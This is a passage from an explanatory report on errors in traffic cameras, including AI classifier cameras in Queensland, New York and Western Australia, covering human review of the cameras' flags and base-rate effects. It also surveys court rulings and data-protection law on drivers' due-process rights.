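England's false activations were too thinly spread for anyone to notice a pattern. On average, each of the 154 cameras produced one about every three months, and each of the 22 police force areas had about one a fortnight. Not all led to a letter, and the drivers who received one did not know each other. Each faced a plausible accusation, based on an approved device's reading, about a moment they might barely remember.

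Accepting a speeding penalty is also usually cheaper than fighting it. Even people who are fairly sure they are innocent may decide that a court hearing isn't worth the time and risk. Each unchallenged mistake makes the system look a little more accurate than it is, because it leaves the same record as a correct penalty.

More frequent errors may come to light sooner. Singapore wrongly issued 1,523 speeding tickets between 30 October and 8 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restitution for motorists who might have had driving licences suspended* (2026). That is about 38 a day for less than six weeks, whereas England's fault produced fewer than two a day for years. Two cases are weak evidence, but a fault that rarely causes errors may go unnoticed for so long that it harms more people than an obvious one.

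The number of known errors is a minimum, because National Highways' total covers only the period since 2021. The upgrade began in 2019, and ministers told the company to look back that far. The total also predates the discovery of the possible second fault.

Cancelled cases may contain more mistakes. Police cancelled 330,623 speeding cases in 2019–20, or 13% of those they detected, according to the RAC Foundation's *Speed offence detection and disposal* (2022). Nobody recorded the reasons, but the foundation, a motoring research charity, suggests they could include faulty cameras and copied number plates. RAC's *Police drop 1 in 6 speeding cases* reports that the foundation's director, Steve Gooding, urged the Home Office to collect the data. Most cancellations may have nothing to do with cameras, but without recorded reasons, a force could cancel ten cases from the same faulty device without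 noticing the connection.

These findings do not show that cameras make more mistakes than police officers. An error in roughly one activation in 2,260 is a low rate, and officers may well do worse. Little comparable evidence exists about officers, because a visual judgement at the roadside leaves nothing for an auditor to remeasure years later. Baseball has an error rate for its umpires only because cameras track every pitch. To get one for traffic officers, a police force would have to record their stops and have someone else measure the same cars independently.

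## Audits of cameras that use AI to judge what drivers are doing

Even the faulty cameras on England's motorways measured speed correctly. Newer camera systems have the harder task of judging what somebody in a picture is doing. They photograph the inside of a car, or the street in front of a bus, and AI software decides whether the picture shows an offence, such as a driver holding a phone, a passenger wearing a seatbelt under one arm, or a van blocking a bus lane. Queensland, in Australia, first used them in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, and other places are still starting to use them. West Midlands Combined Authority's *Belt up and switch off* (2026) reports that in two weeks, a trial in England captured almost 19,000 images of people driving without seatbelts or using phones.

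### From a picture to a fine

The software is a classifier, trained on pictures that people have labelled. It scores each new picture by how closely it resembles the ones labelled as offences. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator sets the threshold for human review at 0.7. A picture of a driver holding a phone to his ear might score 0.97 and one of a driver holding a wallet 0.74, so a reviewer would see both. A picture of a phone half hidden below the window might score 0.55, and nobody would look at it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would send that picture to a reviewer, but it would also send more pictures of wallets.

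The threshold does a similar job to a speed camera's tolerance, but it is much harder to debate. Voters can argue about whether police should ignore 34 mph in a 30 mph zone, but a score of 0.7 means nothing outside the software, and its meaning may change when the developer retrains the classifier. Queensland feeds the results of weekly checks back into the model to improve it, an official told MPs in Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). Under British type approval, this would require permission. Retraining makes sense for a system that makes a lot of mistakes, but accuracy figures measured before retraining may no longer apply afterwards.

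The human reviewer also has to provide the check that British speed cameras get from an independent second measurement. Human review is more useful here than in speeding cases, because a reviewer can often see a phone in a photograph but can't tell from a single photograph how fast a car was going.

### Queensland's 208 million assessments

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives figures for each stage of this process. The state had nine portable devices, plus fixed cameras over twelve lanes. When the AI flags a possible offence, a reviewer at the company that owns the system looks at the picture, which software has cropped to protect privacy. If that reviewer agrees, two people at the state revenue office examine the case and decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest a fine in court.

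| Stage, 2024 | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Assessments the company's staff reviewed | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Possible offences the revenue office reviewed | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

About one assessment in 1,800 led to a fine. There were fewer cars than assessments because the AI can check one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt. The AI filtered out nearly 99% of the material before human review, and reviewers rejected about 96% of what it flagged. The audit office says the high number of reviews allows more checking while the AI's accuracy improves.

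If the revenue office was right about every case, about 2.59 million flags should have been rejected, and the company's reviewers rejected 99.1% of them, all but 23,000. This is a rough estimate, because the revenue office may have dropped some cases for other reasons. The audit presents these volumes as statistics on accuracy, but it gives no error rates, and a count of fines cannot show how many were right.

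The audit examined how the transport department managed ethical risks. The Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, told MPs that she had not looked at the code. She found that the department had put useful controls in place but had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required for the past year. The department promised to complete one by the end of 2025.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

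Queensland's reviewers rejected most flags, but the classifier may still be quite accurate. Few drivers are committing the offence at any moment, so even a small error rate among the other drivers produces many mistaken flags.

In an invented example, a million cars pass a camera, and 0.5% of the drivers, or 5,000, are holding a phone. The classifier correctly flags 95% of them, or 4,750. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000 drivers, or 9,950. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore false, even though the classifier judges about 99% of drivers correctly.

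If reviewers keep every true flag and remove 98% of the false ones, 199 wrong fines remain, about 4% of all fines. If reviewers come to trust the machine and remove only half of the false flags, 4,975 wrong fines remain, more than the number of correct ones.

The next table adds a case in which the cameras succeed and phone use falls by three-quarters.

| Drivers holding a phone | False flags removed | Correct fines | Wrong fines | Wrong share |
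|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 4,750 | 199 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 4,750 | 4,975 | 51% |
| 0.125% | 98% | 1,188 | 200 | 14% |
| 0.125% | 50% | 1,188 | 4,994 | 81% |

When people put their phones down, the number of wrong fines hardly changes, because there are about as many innocent drivers to misjudge as before. Wrong fines then make up a larger share of all fines, so an authority should expect its evidence to get worse as its cameras change behaviour. If the reviewers in this example stop paying attention, total fines roughly double, and an official who looks only at the total might conclude that more people are using their phones.

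### New York's bus-lane tickets

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York City's buses, uses on-board cameras to ticket vehicles that block bus lanes and stops. The supplier, Hayden AI, says a camera films the lane and a processor on the bus analyses the pictures in real time. The system must recognise a parked car and also determine where the bus lane ends and legal parking begins.

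In 2024, the system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two bus routes, the M79 and the Bx35. NBC New York reports that more than 870 of them were legally parked, and that the problems were in how the kerb was mapped and when warnings were issued. A new enforcement zone should start with 60 days of warnings, but OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) reports that about 3,000 of the tickets went out when drivers should have been getting only warnings. An MTA spokesman said that staff normally use those 60 days to find and fix such glitches, so the timing error probably removed drivers' protection against the mapping error.

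The city's transport department says that a person reviews every violation its cameras record, more than 40,000 a day. It would not say how many people do this or how they missed these errors, according to Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras*. Reviewers could not have seen from a photograph that a warning period was still running, but their failure to catch the legally parked cars is harder to explain. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, told NBC New York that the picture on his summons clearly showed his car short of the line. If he was right, a reviewer approved the ticket despite having the evidence needed to reject it. Operators checking the English motorway cases had no such evidence. Nobody has published how many of the other 870 pictures were as clear as Cuji's.

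The size of the review team limits the time available for each case. If 100 people split 40,000 violations equally in an eight-hour day, each would have 72 seconds per case. With ten people, each would have about seven seconds.

Mapping errors can also lead to repeated tickets for the same person. The fine rises from $50 for a first offence to $250 for the fifth within a year, according to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*, so a resident whose usual legal parking space was mapped as illegal could have run up $750 in five tickets. The MTA says it has cancelled all 3,800 mistaken tickets and is refunding payments. These are only the errors that came to light, and they are a small share of the programme's tickets. Streetsblog's *Ace in the hole* (2025) describes hundreds of thousands of tickets for blocking bus stops and routes in the last months of 2024.

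### Who pays for a passenger's seatbelt?

In Western Australia, the main dispute has been about the rule rather than the software. Drivers there must make sure their passengers wear seatbelts properly (WA Government, *Seatbelts*). On 8 October 2025, after eight months of caution notices, the state began issuing fines and penalty points for offences detected by its new cameras. Within six months, it had issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines worth over A$29 million (Bunch, *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*).

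Some of these drivers had done nothing wrong except fail to notice a passenger's belt. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, told ABC Radio that he had some sympathy, because drivers need to look at the road. In 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group compares the cameras to the Australian government's notorious automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. He says they catch passengers who are handing a dummy to a baby or whose shoulder strap has slipped for a moment.

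The state reasonably answers that a badly worn belt can be as dangerous as none. In *WA AI cameras*, Page quotes Whitby as saying that about 20% of road deaths involve a missing or badly worn belt, and that seatbelt offences had fallen by 75% towards the end of 2025. If these figures are right, the cameras have probably prevented some serious injuries.

Whether someone is wearing a seatbelt properly can be less clear-cut than it sounds. At the hearing on Queensland's audit, one MP described transport law as "very black and white", and another said that people are either wearing a seatbelt or they are not. In New South Wales, however, 88% of the 126,728 seatbelt offences that cameras detected in 2024–25 involved belts worn incorrectly. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) takes these figures from NRMA, a motoring and insurance group. Total seatbelt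 fines in the state rose from roughly 5,400 to 132,755 in a year. When officers enforced the rule, they could decide whether to fine someone for a slipped strap or just give advice.

Western Australia's road safety commissioner, Adrian Warner, said, "Nobody's changed any laws, (but now) we're enforcing at scale." Hartzog and colleagues warned about this change in the scale of enforcement.

Cameras can also change who gets the fine. In Tasmania, a police officer who finds an adult passenger without a belt fines both the passenger and the driver, but if a camera detects the offence, only the driver is fined, according to CarsGuide. The picture shows the number plate, which can be traced to the car's owner, but nothing that gives the passenger's name. NRMA wants New South Wales to let drivers nominate adult passengers to take the fine instead.

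### What appeals show about the reviewers

Western Australian drivers appealed against 3,381 of the first 53,000 fines, and the transport department withdrew about 2,050, or 60% of those appealed. Whitby pointed out that this was less than 4% of all fines and said the vast majority were accurate. Neither percentage is an error rate, because drivers appealed against only about 6% of fines, presumably including many of the most doubtful ones, and some people with good grounds may simply have paid.

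The department also waived some fines that were not mistakes about the picture, in cases where a driver had received several on one day for the same offence. A driver who repeats a habit on every trip cannot change it in response to a letter that has not arrived yet. The West Point programmers faced the same problem of how to count offences, but here officials dealt with it after the fines had gone out.

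According to WhichCar, the department told The West Australian newspaper that an official assesses every image before a fine goes out, and again if the driver asks for a review. An official had therefore approved all 2,050 of the withdrawn fines. The officials were not necessarily careless, because an appeal can supply facts that a photograph lacks. James Lister, who chaired the Queensland hearing, said that constituents with a medical reason not to wear a seatbelt had complained to him about camera fines. One said that a doctor's letter kept in the glove box had satisfied police officers for 38 years. After the cameras came in, drivers apparently needed a new form on file. A reviewer who examined the picture carefully would still have approved the fine.

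By spring 2026, the state was reviewing its penalties, including whether to replace the fine for a first offence with a period of probation. Warner told reporters that simple changes might come by the end of the year but that most would come in 2027 or later. Changing the rule on passengers would take even longer. Taylor put the number of fines at roughly 85,000 by late November 2026, just before four more fixed cameras were due to start issuing them.

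### Do reviewers stay careful?

Reviewers seem able to remove a very large number of false flags, judging by Queensland's figures, but New York's errors suggest that they can also approve tickets when the picture shows nothing wrong. Neither case shows how often reviewers make this mistake in normal work, or whether they become less careful as they get used to the machine.

A better classifier could make this problem worse. If the software in the earlier example wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent drivers, reviewers would get 995 false flags instead of 9,950, along with the same 4,750 true ones. They would confirm about five flags in six, and might reasonably start to trust the software. If they then removed only half of the false flags, about 498 wrong fines would remain, two and a half times as many as with the worse classifier and careful reviewers.

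Rutgers Center for Urban Policy Research's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* recommends training staff in how AI works and where it fails, so that they are more willing to double-check it. This may help with subtle mistakes, although a reviewer needs no knowledge of AI to see that a car is outside a bus lane. Adding reviewers may also help. If two people each independently removed 98% of false flags, only about four of the 9,950 would get through. But both would see the same picture, so a wallet that resembles a phone may fool both. If the second reviewer can see that the first approved the case, their judgements are even less independent.

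Queensland's transport department audits its AI weekly to check that the results agree with human assessments. These audits are useful for finding faults in the AI, but they treat the human answer as correct. If the assessments come from the same people who review the fines, a reviewer who approved every flag would make it look as if the AI had flagged no one by mistake.

An authority could test the reviewers by adding pictures of innocent drivers to their queue without telling them which ones. If they approved 20 out of 1,000, they would be removing 98% of false flags, and if they approved 500, only half. The test would have to use pictures that the AI had wrongly flagged, because obviously innocent drivers are easy to clear. The authority would need to repeat it every few months. It would also need to check a random sample of the pictures that the AI discards, to estimate how many offences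 it misses.

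## Court rulings: what a person accused by a machine is owed

If a reviewer approves a bad case, the driver's remaining protection is to contest it. How much that helps depends on due process, which is the notice, evidence, hearing and impartial decision an authority owes a person before or after a penalty. American and European courts have allowed most camera programmes to continue, but they disagree about how much the authority must prove and how much a driver may find out.

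### May an authority presume that the owner was driving?

Chicago began installing red-light cameras in 2003 and fined the car's owner $90 no matter who was driving. An owner could escape the fine by showing that the car had been stolen or sold, but not by showing that someone else was driving. A group of owners sued, saying the city had fined them for other people's driving, and lost. Judge Easterbrook wrote in *Idris v. City of Chicago, Ill* (2009) that "no one has a fundamental right to run a red light", so the city needed only a rational reason for its rule. He found that it had one, because a camera reliably shows which car ran the light but is less likely to show who drove it. If owners could blame a friend or a child, the city could hardly ever prove them wrong. An owner can also make the driver repay the fine, or stop lending them the car.

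St. Louis was more lenient with owners. Its ordinance penalised the driver, presumed that the owner was driving, and let the owner deny it in an affidavit. The Supreme Court of Missouri struck down the ordinance in *Sarah Tupper, et al. v. City of St. Louis, et al* (2015), finding that it put the burden of persuasion on the owner. Suppose an owner testifies that her brother often takes the car, and the judge thinks either of them could equally well have been driving. She loses if she has to persuade the judge, but wins if she only has to produce some evidence, because the city still has to prove its case.

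Civil law generally permits presumptions like this one, that a car's owner was driving it. But Missouri treats breaches of city ordinances as partly criminal and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges also considered the penalty for a red-light violation in St. Louis, which was $100 and two points on the driver's licence. In 1973, the same court had let Kansas City hold owners strictly liable for parking tickets, partly because the fine was small and did not affect anyone's licence. St. Louis's cameras photographed only the rear of the car, and the court pointed out that a picture of the driver could have proved who was driving without any presumption.

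Chicago won, even though car owners had fewer defences there, because it had made the owner liable for how the car was used and so never had to presume anything about the driver. A legislature can often get round a ban on presuming guilt by redefining the offence in this way, which leaves the small size of the penalty as the owner's main protection.

British law takes a third approach and requires the keeper to name the driver. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), two keepers told the European Court of Human Rights that this violated their right not to incriminate themselves. A camera had recorded Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph in a temporary 40 mph limit. He admitted he was driving, and a court used the admission to convict him. Idris Francis refused to answer and was fined £750 for refusing, while O'Halloran was fined £100 for speeding. The European Court ruled against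 both by 15 votes to 2. It reasoned that people who keep and drive cars accept certain responsibilities, that the police could ask only a narrow question about who was driving, and that a keeper who could not reasonably find out had a defence.

Florida law holds a car's owner responsible for a red-light violation unless the owner swears that somebody else had the car. In March 2026, Judge Steven DeLuca of Broward County dismissed a citation against Kayla McFadden because the law "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused", according to Mid Bay News' *This Bombshell Ruling Could End Red Light Cameras in Florida*. He called such cases "quasi-criminal" and required proof of the driver's identity beyond a reasonable doubt, WFTV reports. He had rejected due process objections to red-light cameras fifteen years earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Judge* (2011).

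| | Whom the law penalises | How an owner who was not driving can avoid the penalty | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | The owner | Only by showing theft, sale or a similar exception | Lawful (2009) |
| Britain | The driver | By naming the driver, or showing that they could not find out | Lawful (2007) |
| St. Louis | The driver, presumed to be the owner | By persuading the court that someone else was driving | Unconstitutional (2015) |
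| Florida | The owner | By swearing that someone else had the car | County judges disagree |

DeLuca's order applies only to McFadden's case. A Pasco County judge had earlier accepted the same argument from a driver facing a $158 penalty, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer Wins Constitutional Challenge to Red-Light Ticket*. But WSH Law reports that judges in Polk and Sarasota counties had rejected constitutional challenges. Local governments do not seem to expect the cameras to disappear. *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that county commissioners approved a contract extension three months after DeLuca's ruling.

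DeLuca also objected that a camera ticket usually puts no points on anyone's licence, so a dangerous driver can keep driving as long as they pay the fines. That may be bad road safety policy, but it is a poor reason to require more proof. The Missouri court applied criminal standards partly because a violation did put points on the driver's licence. It also considered the size of the fine and the partly criminal nature of the proceedings. A state can reasonably choose either a modest fine on the owner or a heavier penalty on a driver it has identified.

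The argument for making owners answer the charge is that they usually know who had the car. That argument doesn't apply when the camera system identifies the wrong vehicle. Nott's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes a Florida man who was cited for passing a stopped school bus on a scooter he did not own, in an area where he had not been. The number plate in the picture was unclear, and he had no special knowledge that would have helped him disprove the citation. The authority cancelled it after news coverage. When the dispute is about the machine, the authority and its supplier have nearly all the evidence.

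### Can a driver cross-examine a camera?

Carmen Goldsmith's red-light ticket in Inglewood, California, cost her $436. At her trial, the prosecution relied on photographs, a short video and testimony from a local police investigator. He had not seen the violation and knew about the equipment mainly from Redflex, the company that ran it. She argued that the pictures and the data printed on them were hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can question the person who made the statement.

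In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected her argument. Under the state's evidence law, only a person can make a statement, so a camera's automatic record cannot be hearsay. For the same reason, the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not help her. The prosecution still had to show that the pictures were what it said they were, and the investigator's testimony was enough. California law also presumes that a printout accurately represents the stored data or image. If a driver produces evidence of a fault, the presumption no longer applies and the prosecution has to prove accuracy.

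This is a sensible way to treat a photograph, since a judge can look at it and a camera can't usefully be questioned. An opinion article in The Hill, *How red-light camera laws could help drive federal AI regulation*, describes using camera pictures without cross-examining the people who maintain the system as a violation of the right to confront one's accuser. *Goldsmith* held otherwise, and it is not clear that such questioning would help most drivers, since the technician might have serviced the camera properly and know nothing about the moment in question.

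The ruling is harder to defend where a driver needs the machine's internal records to show a fault. The pictures in a red-light case may be enough to reveal a mistake, but a speed reading or an AI system's risk score may be just a single number, and nobody can tell whether it is right by looking at it.

### May a driver inspect the data?

German courts have examined this problem in the most depth. They accept readings from a certified device that a trained operator has used according to the instructions, and they order an expert examination only if there is a specific sign of error. This is practical for a country that issues millions of speeding penalties. But a driver needs the data to find such a sign, and for years many courts refused to provide it because the driver had not pointed to an error.

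Some devices did not keep the raw measurements. Suppose, to simplify, that a laser finds a car 50 metres away and, half a second later, 40 metres away. The car appears to have moved 10 metres, at 72 km/h. But if the first pulse hit the windscreen and the second hit the front bumper, 1.5 metres further forward, the car really moved 8.5 metres, at about 61 km/h. Real devices take many readings and have checks against this error. An expert could look for a sudden jump in the full series of readings, but not if the device kept only the final figure of 72 km/h.

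In July 2019, the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland overturned a speeding conviction because the device, a Jenoptik laser scanner, had not stored its raw data. The judges held that a fair trial includes the chance to check an accusation based on technical processes and algorithms. The driver did not have to show an error, because without the data he had no chance to look for one. The ruling applied only in Saarland, and most courts elsewhere in Germany declined to follow it.

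The Federal Constitutional Court took a narrower position in November 2020. A Bavarian driver facing a fine and a one-month driving ban had asked for data that the authorities held but left out of the case file. The court let judges keep relying on standardised measurements, but ruled that the driver was entitled to the same information as the authority so that he could look for errors himself. He had to ask in good time, and the material had to be relevant to his defence. In June 2023, the court declined to hear a complaint that devices must also store raw data, because the complainant had not adequately explained why a right to see existing information should oblige the state to create more.

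A driver in Germany therefore has a right to existing data, but a manufacturer can limit that right by designing a device that deletes its measurements. The people who choose the equipment have an interest in avoiding challenges, which gives them a bad incentive to choose such devices. Storage costs little compared with the camera, and requiring it for type approval would preserve the data for every driver.

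A right to inspect "the device's data" has to cover the systems connected to the device too. Raw speed data would not have exposed the English motorway fault, which was discovered through one challenge on the M5.

### Approved, but not certified

In Italy, the dispute is over the camera's paperwork, which a driver can check without an engineer. The highway code accepts readings from devices with *omologazione*, a technical certification. For years, the transport ministry instead gave cameras an *approvazione*, a simpler approval, and treated the two as equivalent. A driver recorded at 97 km/h on a 90 km/h road near Treviso argued that they were different. In April 2024, the Court of Cassation agreed, because the code describes separate procedures and a ministry circular cannot change a statute.

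Drivers across the country could then appeal on a ground unrelated to their speed. In 2025, the government required authorities to register their cameras in a national database before using them. Drivers can use the database to see which cameras exist, but registering an approved camera does not certify it.

Florida has a similar argument over cameras in school speed zones. Hearing officers in three counties have ruled that the device needs state approval before its readings can be used as evidence, according to Guessing Headlights' *Florida's School Speed Zone Cameras May Be Operating Illegally*. The city of Hollywood replied that the school-zone law does not require this approval. Such cases let off some drivers who were certainly speeding, as the missing certificate did in Ireland. But courts cite certification as their reason for not examining each reading, so an authority that skips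 it can't expect judges to trust its readings.

### Must the driver be able to reach a judge?

Most legal systems allow an official or a computer to impose a small fine without a court. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a case about a minor traffic collision and a fine of 60 marks, as long as the person can then take the case to an independent court. Germany had reclassified such offences as non-criminal, but the European Court held that a government can't remove fair-trial rights by reclassifying an offence. Those rights still applied because the traffic rule applied to everyone and the fine was meant to punish and deter.

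In *Cadène*, *Célice* and *Josseaume*, all decided on 8 March 2012, the Strasbourg court found that France had violated three drivers' right of access to a court. To contest an automated speeding fine, a driver had to send the challenge to a public prosecution official and pay a deposit equal to the fine. The official was supposed to check that the challenge met the formal requirements and, if it did, either pass it on or drop the case. In each of these cases, the official rejected the challenge himself, on grounds he had no power to use. The state then treated the deposit as payment of the fine, which closed the case and meant that the driver had legally accepted the penalty.

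In Hillsborough County, Florida, school-bus cameras began issuing fines before drivers had any way to appeal. WFLA Orlando's *Florida's School Bus Camera Law Faces Scrutiny Over Fairness, Fines* (2025) reports that an appeals process took nearly a year to set up. Hillsborough was then the only county in the state with one, and lawmakers had changed the law to let school districts handle appeals without the courts.

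A hearing also needs somebody who can act on what the driver says. "There's really no wiggle room in the statute here," one Hillsborough judge told a driver, according to WPTV. The judge could still correct a plain mistake, and dismissed one woman's case after she showed that she had never owned the white Ford Explorer in the picture. Chicago's hearings allow more defences, at least in principle. The city told Easterbrook that hearing officers could consider any defence under state law, such as an obscured signal or making way for an ambulance. He also accepted that they could decide on paper, without live witnesses, because a state court could correct their errors.

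A hearing officer's independence is harder to secure when one person hears every case. Tom Santarlas, the sole hearing officer for Hillsborough's school speed zones, ruled on tickets for months before he criticised the programme in public. The county and the sheriff's office said his comments had undermined confidence in the hearings, WTXL reports. They did not address his criticisms. A judge should probably not campaign against a law while applying it, but a hearing officer who repeatedly sees the same defective sign needs some way to report it.

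### How many drivers contest, and what it costs them

Florida publishes unusually full figures. The *Red Light Camera Summary Report* from the state's motor vehicle department (FLHSMV) lists 1,013,761 red-light notices in the year to June 2024. Drivers contested 6,439, or 0.6%. Hearing officers upheld 4,112, dismissed 1,204, and had yet to decide the rest. The table also includes figures that camera companies gave to local television stations. The school speed zone figures come from ABC Action News' *Inside the fight to challenge a school speed zone violation*, and the school bus figures come from WPTV's *What's the point*.

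| Florida programme | Notices | Contested | Share of decided cases the driver won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light cameras, 2023–24 | 1,013,761 | 0.6% | 23% |
| School speed zones, one company's cameras | Nearly 500,000 | About 0.6% | No more than about 10% |
| School buses, Hillsborough County | Not given | About 1,100 hearings | Just over 10% |

The red-light figures don't include every challenge. In the previous year, about 27% of notices became formal traffic citations, mostly because nobody had paid or contested them in time, and a driver can still fight a citation in court. Even so, very few people contest the notice itself, which is the first and simplest option.

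A spokesman for the speed-zone company took its low number of dismissals as a sign that the programme works, but it could equally mean that contesting isn't worth the money. Under Florida's red-light law (*Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Program; administration; report*, Florida Senate, 2025), a driver who loses at the hearing may have to pay up to $250 in costs on top of the $158 penalty, for a total of $408. At that maximum, a driver needs a 61% chance of winning to break even, before counting a morning off work. Only 23% won. If the hearing officer charged $50 instead, the break-even chance would be 24%.

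So a driver who is fairly sure of being innocent, but has only their word for it, is usually better off paying. WSFL's *Florida man spends more fighting school bus camera ticket than the fine* reports that a Hillsborough driver named Shultz appealed instead, lost, and then challenged the process itself. Hillsborough also charges extra fees for appealing a $100 speed-zone fine, according to WPTV.

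Delay makes a ticket harder to contest. When a notice arrives two weeks later, the driver has to remember an ordinary journey, and Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *Speeding into the Future* points out that any evidence may by then be hard to preserve. A driver with a dashboard camera may already have recorded over the footage. Software can help. Pasquale discusses DoNotPay, a chatbot that guides people through challenges to parking tickets, but warns that such programs can mislead people about their rights. They also cannot supply records that the authority withholds.

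Success rates are a poor measure of accuracy for the same reason. In Western Australia, about 6% of people contested their AI-camera seatbelt fines, and 60% of those succeeded. Florida drivers contested red-light tickets a tenth as often, and those who did won less than half as often. This may mean that Florida's tickets are more accurate, that its hearing officers are stricter, or that running a red light is harder to dispute than wearing a seatbelt incorrectly. Nobody can tell which without an independent check of uncontested tickets.

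### Technological due process

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated systems mix two activities that American law keeps apart, making general rules and deciding individual cases. When an agency makes a general rule, it normally has to publish a draft and invite comments. When it decides an individual case, it owes the person notice and a hearing. A programmer who writes code for an agency may change the rule without public comment, and the agency then uses the code to decide cases without a meaningful hearing. The 52 student programs for one speeding law show how coding can change a rule, since each contained a different version that no legislature had approved.

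Citron proposed that agencies publish their code, test it and let the public comment on the policy it contains. Every decision should leave an audit trail of the facts and rules the system applied, so that a person can find out why it went against them. Hearing officers should learn about automation bias and explain in detail any reliance on a computer's finding. She also advised agencies not to automate decisions that call for discretion.

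To decide which procedures a person is owed, American courts applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. A $5,000 expert examination of the software fails this test badly for a single $100 ticket. But Citron argued that one examination may serve everyone affected by the same program. If a fault would make 10,000 tickets wrong, $1 million is at stake, and even a 1% chance of finding such a fault is worth $10,000.

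This is the paper's most useful idea for traffic cameras, because their errors often share a cause. It also suggests that individual hearings are the wrong place for most of the checking of cameras. Hearing officers can't audit a camera network one driver at a time, and few drivers will pay for a test that mainly benefits other drivers.

### Rights against decisions by machine alone

European data protection law restricts automated decisions themselves. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give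 their view and contest the decision.

A separate European directive covers police and prosecutors, and its Article 11 has a similar rule. A law may authorise a fully automated decision if it also provides safeguards, which must include the right to human intervention. So under either text, a country can pass a law allowing automatic speeding fines.

The word "solely" leaves a larger gap, because an authority can say that a person made the decision if one official clicks a button before the letter goes out. In a case before the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida, an enforcement officer testified that she reviewed the pictures and pressed "accept", after which the camera company sent the citation to the court. The trial judge dismissed the ticket because the law required an officer to issue it. In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), Florida's Supreme Court held that companies could sort the images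 under a city's written guidelines if an officer decided whether to issue a citation, but it set no minimum time for the officer's review.

In December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then turned down. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, the lender would have been responsible for a decision it could not explain, and the agency, which could explain it, would have had no obligation to the woman.

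By the same reasoning, a flag from an AI camera might count as the real decision if reviewers nearly always confirm it. The judgment concerned a private lender, so it does not settle the matter for police, but it suggests testing how often reviewers overrule the machine and why. A team that approved every flag in seven seconds would fail that test, while Queensland's reviewers, who reject 96% of flags, would easily pass.

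Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a version of this test into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act now also lets organisations make such decisions for most purposes, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Police have a separate version of these rules.

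This moves the protection from before the decision to after it, so it depends on people complaining. Judging by the Florida figures, fewer than one in a hundred might do so. A right to human intervention also does little good if the human has only the machine's evidence to go on, as on the English motorways.

### How far can a small fine justify a light procedure?

The argument for quick, cheap procedures is strong for an ordinary ticket. A 30-minute hearing for each of Florida's million notices a year would take about 500,000 hours, roughly the working time of 300 full-time officials. Drivers would pay for the hearings through higher fines or taxes, and most of those ticketed did run the light. An innocent driver who loses $100 has been wronged, but can usually bear the loss.

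The argument depends on the penalty being small, and often it isn't. A driver who already has nine points may lose the licence and a job over three more, which might not affect another driver at all. The fifth bus-lane ticket in New York costs five times as much as the first. Welfare agencies have similarly reversed the burden of proof for debts far larger than any traffic fine. A fair system would add protection as the penalty grows, such as a full hearing before any penalty that leads to disqualification. The Missouri court did something like this when it considered the points as well as the $100 fine.

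It also assumes that mistakes are independent, so each one affects only a single small fine. When thousands of tickets depend on one setting, the amount in dispute is the total of all those fines. Yet each driver still has too little at stake to investigate, and the authority saves money by not checking.

A class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, can combine those small sums into a case worth bringing. Chicago faced one over claims that it had skipped a required second notice before finding drivers liable and had misstated when late penalties would begin. A judge let the case go ahead, according to ABA Journal's *Judge allows suit alleging Chicago botched red-light camera notices*, and the city later settled for $38.75 million.

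Such suits are slow and uncertain. WPTV's *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* describes a series of obstacles to Florida drivers' cases. But *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that a judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss a driver's challenge to how Hillsborough handles appeals of school-bus camera tickets, and that the driver is now seeking class action status.

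## Ticket data: how cameras and police officers differ in whom they punish

Large sets of ticket records show more about whether enforcement falls evenly on different groups than court rulings do, because courts usually deal with one driver or one ordinance at a time. The records support much of Joh's complaint about biased officers. In Chicago they also show a wide racial gap in camera tickets, even though the cameras treat passing drivers much more evenly than the police do.

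### The spike at 9 mph over the limit

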